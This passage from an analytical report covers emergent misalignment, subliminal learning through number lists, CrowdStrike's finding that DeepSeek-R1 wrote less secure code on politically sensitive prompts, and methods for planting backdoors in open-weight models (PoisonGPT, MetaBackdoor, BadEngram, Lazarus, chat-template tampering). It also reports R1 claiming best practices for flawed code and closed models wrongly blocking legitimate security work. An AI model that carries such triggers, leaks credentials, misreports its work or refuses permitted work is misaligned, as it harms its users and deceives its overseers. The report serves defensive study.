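Li and colleagues also dispute an earlier finding that misalignment corresponds to much the same direction in a model's internal activity, whatever the training data. They took a model trained on bad medical advice and subtracted misalignment directions from its activity while it answered. Subtracting the model's own direction cut the rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but subtracting the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.28%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that even where the directions match, different parts of the network may be responsible.

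The researchers' case against the character explanation is weaker. They instructed ordinary models to act evil and found no consistent link between harm and distance from the training data. But instructing a model to play a villain in every answer differs from training that strengthens a harmful character. Such training could strengthen the character most on questions that resemble the examples, so finding more harm on those questions would fit both explanations. Distance helps predict which questions will get harmful answers, but it doesn't explain why a model trained on insecure code should give harmful answers rather than careless ones.

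### Subliminal learning

Experts can find the flaws in insecure code, but some harmful training data has no flaws they could detect by inspecting it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) trained models on lists of numbers that passed on a preference for owls. They call this effect subliminal learning and first reported it in July 2025.

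Developers often train one model, the "student", on the output of another, the "teacher". In this experiment, the researchers used a system prompt to tell the teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls. They then had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers and discarded any answer that was not a plain list. They fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, without the owl prompt, on 10,000 of the lists. This student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a teacher without the owl prompt had no comparable effect.

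Misalignment spread the same way. The team used GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code as the teacher and removed every list containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of teachers trained on secure or educational code. A student trained on the misaligned teacher's correct solutions to school maths problems gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, even though the filter had removed 56% of the teacher's solutions.

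The teacher and student generally have to start from the same base model, meaning the same weights before either is fine-tuned. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably affect Qwen2.5-7B, or vice versa. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, and an OpenAI developer reportedly said that both began from the same weights. If the numbers contained a coded reference to owls, other models should have been able to learn from it too.

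### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher and student both start with weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher takes one small training step of size $\varepsilon$ in the direction $\Delta_T$, towards liking owls. The teacher's outputs on every input $x$, including number sequences, then change slightly, by about $\varepsilon J(x)\Delta_T$, where $J(x)$ measures how much each output changes with each weight.

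The student now takes one step to make its outputs more like the teacher's. For a loss equal to the squared difference between their outputs, the student moves in this direction, where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the training inputs:

$$\Delta_S\approx 2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\,\Delta_T\right]$$

Multiplying the two directions together shows how far they agree:

$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T\approx 2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\|J(x)\,\Delta_T\|^2\;\ge\;0$$

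An average of squares can't be negative, whatever the inputs are about, so the student moves either at least partly in the teacher's direction or at a right angle to it. If it moves even partly in the teacher's direction, a small enough step also makes the student better at what the teacher had learned, in this case preferring owls.

If the two models start with different weights, their outputs already differ for reasons unrelated to owls. The student's step then mostly reduces those differences, so the argument fails.

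The theorem covers a single tiny training step in which the student is trained on the teacher's full outputs. In the experiments, the student took many steps and trained only on filtered samples. The theorem therefore helps explain subliminal learning but can't be used to predict how strong it will be.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found subliminal learning much less dependable in open-weight models. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The effect was strongest when the added set was medium-sized, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a Qwen model named the wolf 8.9% of the time before training. After training, it did so 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only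 12.9% with no system prompt. The researchers found no effect in Llama 3.1.

The title is too strong, since Cloud and colleagues also found subliminal learning without LoRA, in a small classifier of handwritten digits. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether LoRA explains the stronger results with GPT models. But Nief and colleagues give good reason to think an attacker could not rely on the method without knowing how the victim will train and use the model.

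### Why reading the examples is not enough

Reading training examples one by one does not always reveal what a model will learn from them. In the insecure-code experiment, the same flawed answers caused broad misalignment when paired with one set of requests but not when paired with another. A reviewer who found every flaw in the code would still have had no obvious reason to expect the model to praise Nazis.

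The number lists contained no flaw to find. Cloud and colleagues inspected the most common outputs by hand and asked a language model to identify the hidden trait, but its guesses were no better than chance. When they put the examples into a model's prompt instead of training on them, the model's favourite animal did not reliably change, so the lists affected a model only through its weights.

An attacker could exploit this by offering apparently harmless training data for a popular open-weight model, since anyone can use the same base model as a teacher. The experiments show that such an attack is possible, but they don't show that anyone has carried one out. A company can also pass on a fault by accident when it trains a new model on an older one's output. Emergent misalignment might explain some of the flawed code that DeepSeek-R1 writes on politically sensitive subjects, but this is only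 a hypothesis.

Cloud and colleagues recommend that developers record which model produced their training data and how that model was trained. For the owl numbers, this record would have revealed the teacher's system prompt, which nobody could have worked out from the lists.

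## Flawed code from DeepSeek-R1 on politically sensitive subjects

DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, may write less secure code when its instructions mention groups or places that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The main evidence is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a study by CrowdStrike, a US company that sells security software. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek intended the effect, and the one independent attempt to repeat the result did not reproduce it.

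### 30,250 requests for code

CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases, web development and cryptography. In the system prompt, it told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, then added a phrase about the customer, such as "for a financial institution", a geopolitical phrase, such as "based in Tibet", or both. Because a model's answers vary, CrowdStrike sent each task five times with each of 121 wordings, for a total of 250 requests per wording and 30,250 per model.

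They ran the full 671-billion-parameter model directly from its published weights, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the results. Another language model scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% of the rounded baseline. CrowdStrike calls it "almost 50%", which is fair if the unrounded baseline was close to 18.5%, because the increase would then be 47%.

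In one example, the researchers asked for code to process PayPal payments. R1 wrote a secure version when the prompt named no customer. When the customer was a financial institution in Tibet, it wrote passwords or similar secrets directly into the code, handled users' data unsafely and made errors that would have stopped the program from running. It still claimed to have followed PayPal's best practices.

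In a follow-up test, R1 built a website for a Uyghur community group, and anyone could open the site's administrator pages without logging in. CrowdStrike repeated the test several times and found severe flaws every time, while a football fan club's website had milder ones. But the Uyghur prompt combined many triggers, and the company gives no comparable figures for the fan club.

### Refusals after a finished plan

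R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. CrowdStrike reports that Western models almost always wrote the code.

R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the researchers could read what came before each refusal. They often found a detailed plan, including system requirements and pieces of code, and occasionally a remark that Falun Gong was a sensitive group, but the final answer was a one-line apology. Since no outside filter was running, the refusals must have come from the model's weights.

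One possible explanation is that DeepSeek trained the model to avoid sensitive subjects more thoroughly in its final answers than in its reasoning. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT, a Chinese research institute, and the company Ant Group also found sensitive categories in 6% of R1's reasoning processes and called this a new type of content risk.

The refusals are better evidence of political training than the flawed code is. The gap in refusals, between 45% and almost zero, is hard to attribute to chance or a judge's mistakes, but both could have contributed to the 8.2-point gap in flawed code.

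### Could the rise be chance?

If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, the Tibet figure means 68 vulnerable answers compared with 47 or 48. The usual test for a difference between two proportions gives:

$$z=\frac{0.272-0.190}{\sqrt{2\times0.231\times0.769/250}}\approx2.2$$

Here 0.231 is the average of the two rates and 0.769 is one minus that average. A difference this large in either direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time. That would be reasonable evidence from a single comparison, but 121 wordings allow 120 comparisons with the baseline. If none of the phrases had any effect, chance alone would produce three or four differences this large, on average.

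This calculation is approximate because it treats the five answers to each task as independent, which they are not, and ignores that both conditions used the same tasks. CrowdStrike says that several phrases had statistically significant effects and that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet made code significantly less secure. Consistent results for several related phrases would be much harder to explain by chance. However, the company does not name its statistical test, say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons, or publish the rates for most wordings. Uren suspects that CrowdStrike picked out an especially bad case, since the company gives no figure for Tibet outside industrial control systems.

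Results released earlier make the Tibet figure look weaker. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, which summarises a *Washington Post* report from September 2025, gives a flaw rate of 22.8% when the request for an industrial control system did not mention Tibet. If both figures come from the same runs, which is not certain, mentioning Tibet added only 4.4 percentage points, or 11 answers out of 250, which could easily be chance.

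The same report gives a flaw rate of 42.1% for the militant group Islamic State, whose requests R1 refused 61% of the time. Since R1 answered at most 39% of these requests, the 42.1% must be a share of the programs it wrote, not of all requests. R1 may have refused some kinds of task more often than others, so the programs it wrote may not be comparable with the baseline.

### The judge and the missing controls

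To check the automated judge, a CrowdStrike employee scored 85 randomly chosen answers. The judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code, which means it was wrong about eight times. An error rate of 9% may seem too high for measuring a difference of 8.2 points, but errors that affect all wordings equally make a real difference look smaller. If $v$ is the true share of vulnerable programs, $s$ the share of those that the judge catches and $f$ the share of secure programs that it wrongly flags, the measured share $m$ is:

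$$m=sv+f(1-v)\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta m=(s-f)\,\Delta v$$

With $s$ at 91% and $f$ at 9%, a measured rise of 8.2 points would mean a true rise of 10 points. A judge that treats the wordings differently would be a greater problem. For example, it might be stricter with a program that mentions Tibet in its comments. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether the judge's input included the added phrases, and 85 answers are too few to check its accuracy separately for 121 wordings.

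The comparison with other models is also incomplete. CrowdStrike tested many models but describes only two Western open ones, and it gives their flaw rates only for prompts without the added phrases. Readers therefore can't tell whether the word "Tibet" also made those models' code worse.

CrowdStrike argues that the phrases were irrelevant to the tasks, so an unbiased model would have ignored them. But irrelevant details can affect other models' code too. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) told two models the nationality, gender and experience of the person they were helping. The share of programming problems solved by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then fell by 1.54 percentage points on average, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B solved 3.4 to 5.7% more problems. They found no systematic effect on security flaws, which makes R1's result more unusual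 if it is real.

R1 may also have written flawed code simply because the added phrases made the requests confusing. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) reports that models write more vulnerable code when a request is less clear, complete and consistent. A payment program for an industrial control system in Tibet is an odd request. A good control would name an equally odd and politically neutral place, but the only place on CrowdStrike's list that isn't sensitive in China is the United States.

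CrowdStrike profits when companies worry about the security of AI tools, though it published its full list of phrases and warned that other countries' models might have similar biases. The OECD's incident monitor classifies the finding as an actual AI incident in its entry *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups*. However, an AI system made that classification from news reports, and the entry doesn't identify any program in use that contained such a flaw.

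### An attempt to repeat the result

Two researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety, tried to reproduce the finding. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, written by one of them, gersonkroiz, describes a test of two political triggers and a control on 20 tasks, with five answers per task. The researchers saw no noticeable difference in security. They also tried a simpler yes-or-no judge and 282 samples from an established security test, and again saw no noticeable difference.

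The first test was too small to rule out the effect CrowdStrike reported. With 100 answers per wording and a baseline of 19% vulnerable code, a true rise of 8.2 points would reach statistical significance less than a third of the time. The test's actual baseline was 85%, which left little room for an increase. One reader checked the answers and agreed that R1 had written very insecure code, so the tasks may have made flaws likely, or the two teams may have used different thresholds for calling code vulnerable.

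The test of the 282 samples used static analysis, in which a program scans code for known dangerous patterns, instead of a language-model judge. Static analysis misses real flaws. In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) examined 90 programs, from six categories, in which two such scanners had found nothing, and judged 24 vulnerable.

gersonkroiz also found that R1 solved ordinary programming problems as well as before, even when the prompt was openly hostile to the Communist Party. In one set of problems it began to refuse only when the prompt linked the customer to a "Falun Gong terrorist group". This is difficult to reconcile with CrowdStrike's 45% refusal rate, though the tasks and prompts were different. The researchers warn that they had no security background and that CrowdStrike had left out details they needed.

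### Newer models and official tests

The closest follow-up on newer models is *What's in America's Code?* by Booz Allen Hamilton, a US government contractor, which tested four Chinese models and one American model in 2026. The prompts followed CrowdStrike's pattern and included Tibet, Falun Gong and a Uyghur human rights group. But the published flaw rates compare only a neutral prompt with one that mentions a US government agency, so they don't show whether the Tibet effect persists in DeepSeek's newer model. The table also gives refusal rates for US government tasks on subjects sensitive in China.

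| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (China) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 (China) | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (China) | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (China) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (US) | −18% | 2% |

The vulnerability score of DeepSeek's newer model changed very little, and Kimi's didn't change. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* explains that these scores come from a single task, building an administrator's console. It also reports that Kimi had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models, so it would be wrong to claim that Chinese models in general write worse code.

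Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities and attributes the shortfall to refusals. It also claims that the Chinese models refused every China-related request in a set of paired prompts while accepting the Russian equivalents, which is hard to reconcile with refusal rates as low as 8%. The company sells AI evaluation services. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and researcher at King's College London, told Fox News that the evidence does not fully support the report's stronger claims and that unnatural political keywords may themselves change a model's output.

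Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports the main findings of an evaluation of DeepSeek's models by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted it from the user's task. DeepSeek models also gave four times as many inaccurate or misleading answers to politically sensitive questions. These findings support the claim that the models have a political slant, but they are not evidence that the slant makes their code less secure.

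### What Chinese law requires

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". According to CrowdStrike's summary, the measures ban content that could incite subversion of state power, endanger national security or undermine national unity. Providers must also explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. Companies must pass a content security assessment before releasing a model publicly, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

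These rules govern what a model may say, and none that CrowdStrike describes requires insecure code. A developer could try to comply by removing banned material from the pretraining data, by training the model afterward to refuse or give approved answers, or by filtering the finished service. Only the first two methods change the model's weights, and R1's refusals show that at least part of its censorship is in the weights.

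### Sabotage, side effect or association

The most alarming explanation is that DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage people the Chinese government dislikes. A policy brief from the US think tank FDD (2025) linked CrowdStrike's findings to the threat of Chinese influence and cyber espionage. Occasional flaws would be easy to deny and could let hackers in later. But this kind of sabotage would be unreliable if about 73% of the code for the Tibetan control system was still acceptable, and frequent refusals would alert the target. In the earlier results, R1 also wrote its most secure code for American projects, which counts against a plan to sabotage the United States.

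CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code, but says it lacks the information to establish the cause. It suggests that political training taught R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, and that this affected its code through emergent misalignment. A simpler possible explanation is that a model that has learned to refuse certain customers might give them hasty, incomplete answers when it does not refuse.

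Political training can affect subjects beyond politics. CEIAS, an institute that studies Asia, cites research that found Communist Party slogans in R1's answers about culture and tourism. But slogans in travel advice are much more closely related to political training than errors in a payment program are.

The third possibility is that R1 picked up the association in pretraining, without any political instruction from DeepSeek. The web contains far more good code for American companies than for Tibetan ones, and Chinese state media describe some of these groups as criminals. Models from other countries learn from such text too. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. The high flaw rate for Islamic State also fits this explanation, since hostility to that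 group is not limited to China.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Researchers could run CrowdStrike's test on successive versions of the model. If the pretrained version already writes worse code when a prompt mentions Tibet, before any training in refusals, pretraining is the likelier source. If the effect appears only later, political training or sabotage is likelier. *R1dacted* (2025) made a similar comparison for censorship and found that DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, censored its answers much less often than R1 on the same 10,030 prompts. This suggests that R1's later training played a large role, but the researchers had chosen the prompts because R1 censored them, which exaggerates the gap.

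CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model, made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. It often had even stronger biases than R1, although its training did not include DeepSeek's pretraining data. Either the bias came from R1's answers, or Llama already had it. Running the same prompts on the original Llama would help to show which.

Testers could examine the flaws to distinguish sabotage from a side effect. A saboteur would want code that runs and looks sound but has a weakness an attacker can use, preferably the same one each time. R1's broken payment program looks more like a general loss of quality. Researchers could also train a clean model only to follow Chinese content rules, with no bad code in the data, and see whether its programs for Tibetan customers got worse. If they did, a side effect would be enough to explain the result, though sabotage would still be possible.

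DeepSeek's training records would be more direct evidence. If they showed insecure programs paired with the names of banned groups, or a reward for writing such programs, that would point strongly to sabotage. DeepSeek had not answered the *Washington Post*'s request for comment when the first results appeared. Chinese regulators can require the company to explain its training data, but outside researchers can't.

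## Open-weight models altered before users download them

CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 with the weights that DeepSeek published. But many people who run an open-weight model use a copy that someone else has altered, and that person could have added a backdoor. In 2026, several researchers showed how easily this can be done. One spent less than $100, and a team at Microsoft rewrote only seven neurons. These were demonstrations, but attackers are known to have targeted real users by hiding ordinary malicious code in model files and AI tools, which is a different problem from a backdoor in the model itself.

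### From the developer to the user

The developer of an open-weight model uploads its weights to a site such as Hugging Face, where other people download them and make new versions. Some fine-tune the model for a particular job. Others merge it with a second model by combining the two sets of weights, or compress it by storing each weight less precisely so that it runs on a cheaper computer. They upload the results, which someone else may alter again. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) write in *Lazare, veni foras* that people who run AI agents on their own machines often use one of these versions instead of the original release.

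A malicious party can act at any of these steps, or inside the developer's company before release. An intruder could also replace the model file on a user's own servers. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) notes that an attacker could get the necessary access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, so models that a company built itself are also at risk.

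A familiar name gives users little protection. People who republish a model usually keep its name in the title, so users can identify the original model but not any later changes to its weights. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher planted the same backdoor in five major models with different designs, each with one small round of fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues add that a model's popularity is not evidence of its safety either.

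Altered models are common, and most of their makers disclose the changes. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that a search on Hugging Face for "abliterated", a term for models changed so that they stop refusing requests, finds more than 8,000 models. Users would therefore find thousands of openly altered models alongside any that were altered secretly.

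### PoisonGPT and one false fact

In a 2023 demonstration known as PoisonGPT, the company Mithril Security edited the open-weight model GPT-J to state one chosen falsehood. The researchers uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face and showed that it still did as well as usual on standard benchmarks.

They used a rank-one edit, and a little algebra shows why such an edit can leave the rest of a model's knowledge alone. A layer of the model multiplies its input $x$ by a grid of weights $W$. The edit adds a second, very simple grid, made from two lists of numbers $u$ and $v$:

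$$(W+uv^{\top})\,x=Wx+u\,(v^{\top}x)$$

The extra term is large only when $x$ resembles $v$. If $v$ matches the model's internal pattern for one subject, the edit changes the model's output about that subject and hardly affects anything else. The error needed no trigger, so anyone who asked about the planted fact would have seen it at once, but a tester would have had to know which fact to ask about.

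### Backdoors planted by fine-tuning

PoisonGPT could mislead a reader. The demonstrations of 2026 mostly concern agents, which can do much more damage with a few wrong words.

The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that the researchers then ran the model through an unaltered copy of Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. When the trigger appeared, the model handed over the project's credentials. ProjectDiscovery said of companies' security tools that "almost nothing you run today would notice". Help Net Security gives no success rate for the attack.

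Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for the security company Semgrep, ran a similar experiment. She needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. The model then reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed varies with the training settings, so ten is not a general minimum.

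A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own data may not remove a backdoor. Clean fine-tuning eventually removed one in Souly and colleagues' experiments with Llama. It worked less well on MetaBackdoor, which researchers from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo planted with as few as 90 poisoned examples. The attack still succeeded about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task, according to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026).

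MetaBackdoor's trigger is the length of the input, so there is no suspicious word for a filter to find. An ordinary conversation can activate the backdoor just by getting long enough. In one test, once a conversation had passed 700 tokens, the model tried to email its contents to an outsider in 75% of trials. The email function was fake, and the researchers warn that the result depends on the model and the software around it.

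Checking a downloaded model is not enough if a company then fine-tunes it on a poisoned dataset. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), by Microsoft security researchers, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can hijack coding agents and cause an attacker's code to run on the victim's computer.

### BadEngram and the model's memory

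Some newer open-weight models have a built-in memory, a very large table of values learned in training. Short sequences of tokens in the input determine which rows the model fetches. It then adds the fetched values to its calculation, roughly as follows:

$$\Delta h=\alpha\,W e$$

Here $e$ stands for the fetched values, $W$ for a grid of weights that converts them into a usable form, and $\alpha$ for a gate between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the result the model adds to its internal state $h$. All of this is part of the model's weights, unlike the documents a chatbot retrieves from the web.

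In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) at Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe tested whether a backdoor could be confined to this memory. In a tiny model built for the purpose, the planted behaviour appeared in 96.6% of tests with the trigger and 0.1% of tests without it. When they restored the original memory values or closed the gates, the attack success rate fell to 0.32% or less, which is good evidence that the backdoor worked only through the memory.

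Fogel and colleagues then altered Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a full-sized model, so that the trigger would stop it from refusing harmful requests. They changed 0.019% of its parameters, or tens of millions of numbers. They used a separately altered copy for each of two standard collections of requests. With the trigger, the copies complied with 47.8% of the requests in one collection and 64.0% in the other, compared with 0.9% and 0.0% without it.

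A user who compared only the main part of the model with the original would not detect a change to the memory. This could happen if a developer distributes the memory as a separate file. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the memory comes in the same files as the rest of the model, so comparing the complete files with the originals would reveal the change. Fogel and colleagues assumed that the victim accepts the altered file, and they published a program that checks the memory before the model loads.

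A backdoor that switches off a model's refusals would be of limited use to an attacker, because anyone who wants an open-weight model without refusals can already download one. It would matter more to a company that offers the model to the public and relies on its refusals, because an outsider who knew the trigger could disable them.

### Seven neurons

Microsoft's technique, Lazarus, changes far fewer weights. In a typical language model, many layers contain thousands of neurons, and each layer's output is a sum of their contributions:

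$$\text{output}(h)=\sum_{n}a_n(h)\,w_n$$

Here $a_n(h)$ is how strongly neuron $n$ responds to the model's internal state $h$, and $w_n$ is the direction in which the neuron pushes the result. Some neurons are dormant, meaning that $a_n(h)$ stays near zero on ordinary text. Zeng and colleagues rewrote a few of these to respond only when the trigger is present, and then to push the model towards the successive words of a command. The rest of the sum stays almost the same, so the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

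The attacker needs about one neuron for each token in the command. This hardly limits the damage, because a short command can fetch a larger program, as in Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor. The trigger can be as ordinary as a date.

The researchers edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-8B. Fitting the edit required only 23 recorded agent sessions, seven of them with the trigger, and little more computing power than running the model. The altered model predicted the full test command in at least 98.8% of new sessions with the trigger and in none of more than 2,100 sessions without it. The true rate without the trigger could still be as high as about 0.14%, at 95% confidence.

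The abstract overstates Qwen3.6-27B's vulnerability by calling it and Gemma-4-31B-IT "equally vulnerable". The attack on Qwen worked 51.0% of the time with 23 sessions and 83.7% with 2,393. An attacker who uploads a model can't know which agent program its users will run, and the attack was even less reliable when the command had to suit different programs, each of which accepts commands only in its own format. A single edit to Qwen produced the correct command 74.8% of the time for one program, 26.2% for another, and 40% for a third whose format was not in the data used to fit the edit.

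Most of these figures also come from recorded sessions, in which the researchers checked the model's predictions against a fixed text. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that letting triggered agents write and act freely in tests would help show whether the results extend to complete attacks.

Ordinary benchmarks would not have exposed the edit. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen3.6-27B solved before and after the edit when no trigger was present.

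| Test | Original | Edited, trigger in the user's request | Edited, trigger later in the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 61.7 | 57.5 | 60.4 |
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 65.8 | 65.4 | 65.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 46.6 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The largest drop is on Terminal-Bench, from 41 to 37 of 88 tasks, which could easily be chance. A user who noticed it might also blame compression or fine-tuning.

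Zeng and colleagues report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered the core idea in February 2026 while running the Opus 4.5 model. They take this as a sign that such tools make attacks on weights easier for people with less expertise.

ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* quotes Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, who accepts that the research justifies preparation but thinks its "framing gets ahead of the evidence". He has a point about the term "sleeper agent", which makes the attack sound more mysterious than it is. The attacker has to be able to change the model file, and someone with that access to a company's systems may have simpler ways to do harm. But a stranger can publish an altered model on a public site without such access, and then only needs a victim to download it.

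### Malicious code in a model file

A model file can be dangerous even if the model in it is sound. Developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a format that can run arbitrary code when someone loads the file. F5 Labs researchers cited by Help Net Security say that attackers have hidden programs in model files this way, and warn that a hub's own scanning does not guarantee that a file is safe.

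Malicious code in a model file runs regardless of what the model later writes. A backdoor in the weights consists only of numbers, and it does harm when its trigger appears and a person or an agent acts on the output. Malware scanners can find malicious code, and file formats that hold only numbers prevent it, but neither defense works against a backdoor in the weights.

Attackers can also tamper with the chat template, a small file that comes with a model and formats each conversation for it. In Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation*, researchers altered the template to secretly add instructions whenever the user's message contained a trigger phrase. The model then behaved as if it were backdoored, even though its weights were unchanged from the developer's release.

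Attackers have used trusted names to spread ordinary malicious code to users of AI tools. On 29 October 2026, a marketplace for code-editor extensions offered a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. The tampering did not alter any AI model. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the extension tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to the developer's computer and sent back a list of which passwords and keys were stored there, but not the passwords themselves. Cursor, a code editor that draws on the marketplace, said that at most 5,000 of its users were affected and that Anthropic had not made the malicious version.

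Microsoft says it has not seen attackers use Lazarus. This is only weak evidence about whether attackers use backdoored weights in general, because victims of a well-made backdoor have nothing to report until the trigger appears. Even then, the agent's log records a harmful command but not why the model wrote it, so the victim could easily blame a mistake or a malicious web page.

### What a signature proves

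A cryptographic signature lets a user check that a model file is the one its publisher released. The publisher calculates the file's hash, the kind of short code that Carlini and colleagues proposed for protecting image datasets, and signs it with a private key that only the publisher holds. The user calculates the hash of the downloaded file and checks it against the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed even one weight since the signing, the check fails.

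The check would therefore catch a change to seven neurons in a copy of a signed model, but not the same change made by an employee before the company signed the file, or a backdoor from poisoned training data. A dishonest publisher can also sign a backdoored model, and the signature will be valid. The check also depends on the user confirming that the public key belongs to the intended developer and not to someone with a similar name.

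Signatures become harder to use as people alter a model. Compressing it changes every file, so the developer's signature no longer matches, and the person who compressed it has to add a new one. The user then has to trust that person as well as the developer. Zeng and colleagues recommend a signed record of the model's origin and each later change. They also recommend repeating the signature check after delivery, since an intruder could alter the file on the user's servers.

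### "Establish provenance before behavior"

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models themselves. Their main advice on tampering was to "establish provenance before behavior", which means first confirming that the file is the one the publisher released, then testing what the model does. They argue that no amount of testing can establish what a file is, because testing only shows how it behaves. They advise companies to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an unresolved risk.

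PoisonGPT and Lazarus support this order, since both altered models scored about as well as the originals on benchmarks. But provenance only shows whom a company is trusting. F5 Labs points out that most developers of open-weight models do not disclose their training data, so even a perfect provenance record usually begins with a model whose contents outsiders can't fully check.

A record of the original model also lets companies compare it with any version said to derive from it. Microsoft advises doing this for each new version because legitimate fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while an edit like Lazarus changes a few weights a lot. Comparison is less helpful against backdoors planted by fine-tuning, which may change the weights as broadly as legitimate training does. Scanners can find some edits without the original, but Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers,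 told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires the original.

The guidance also covers changes made without malicious intent. Fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without making it worse at its tasks. The developer of a closed model often provides monitoring and filters to companies that use it through the developer's online service, but companies that run a model's weights themselves have to supply their own. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend keeping several such controls that can be updated quickly, and watching for changes to the sites that distribute a model.

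Microsoft is also building some of these checks into Foundry, its platform for AI models. The Russian-language article *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* lists checks on where models come from, a restriction to trusted publishers, automatic analysis of weights, and cryptographic signatures. Microsoft therefore has a commercial interest in customers preferring vetted models, although that doesn't make its advice wrong.

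### How supporters of open weights respond

In July 2026, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Google and other companies, more than 70 in all, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. The signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models let more people find and fix vulnerabilities, and that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers.

According to CBS News, when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, but their safeguards wrongly classified the work as an attack and blocked it. The company used open-weight models instead.

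Anthropic did not sign the letter. A few days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought it at least as likely that they make them harder to develop. His doubt is reasonable for safeguards that depend on the developer's control, since anyone who has the weights can remove a model's refusals.

Supporters of open weights have a stronger case on hidden backdoors. Outsiders can compare an open model with its original and examine its neurons, which allowed Zeng and colleagues to study three models from three companies. Users of a closed model have to rely on the developer to do this. Closing the weights would keep strangers from republishing altered copies, but an employee with access could still plant a backdoor before release, and nobody outside the company could inspect the weights.

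## Screening training data and limiting the harm it can do

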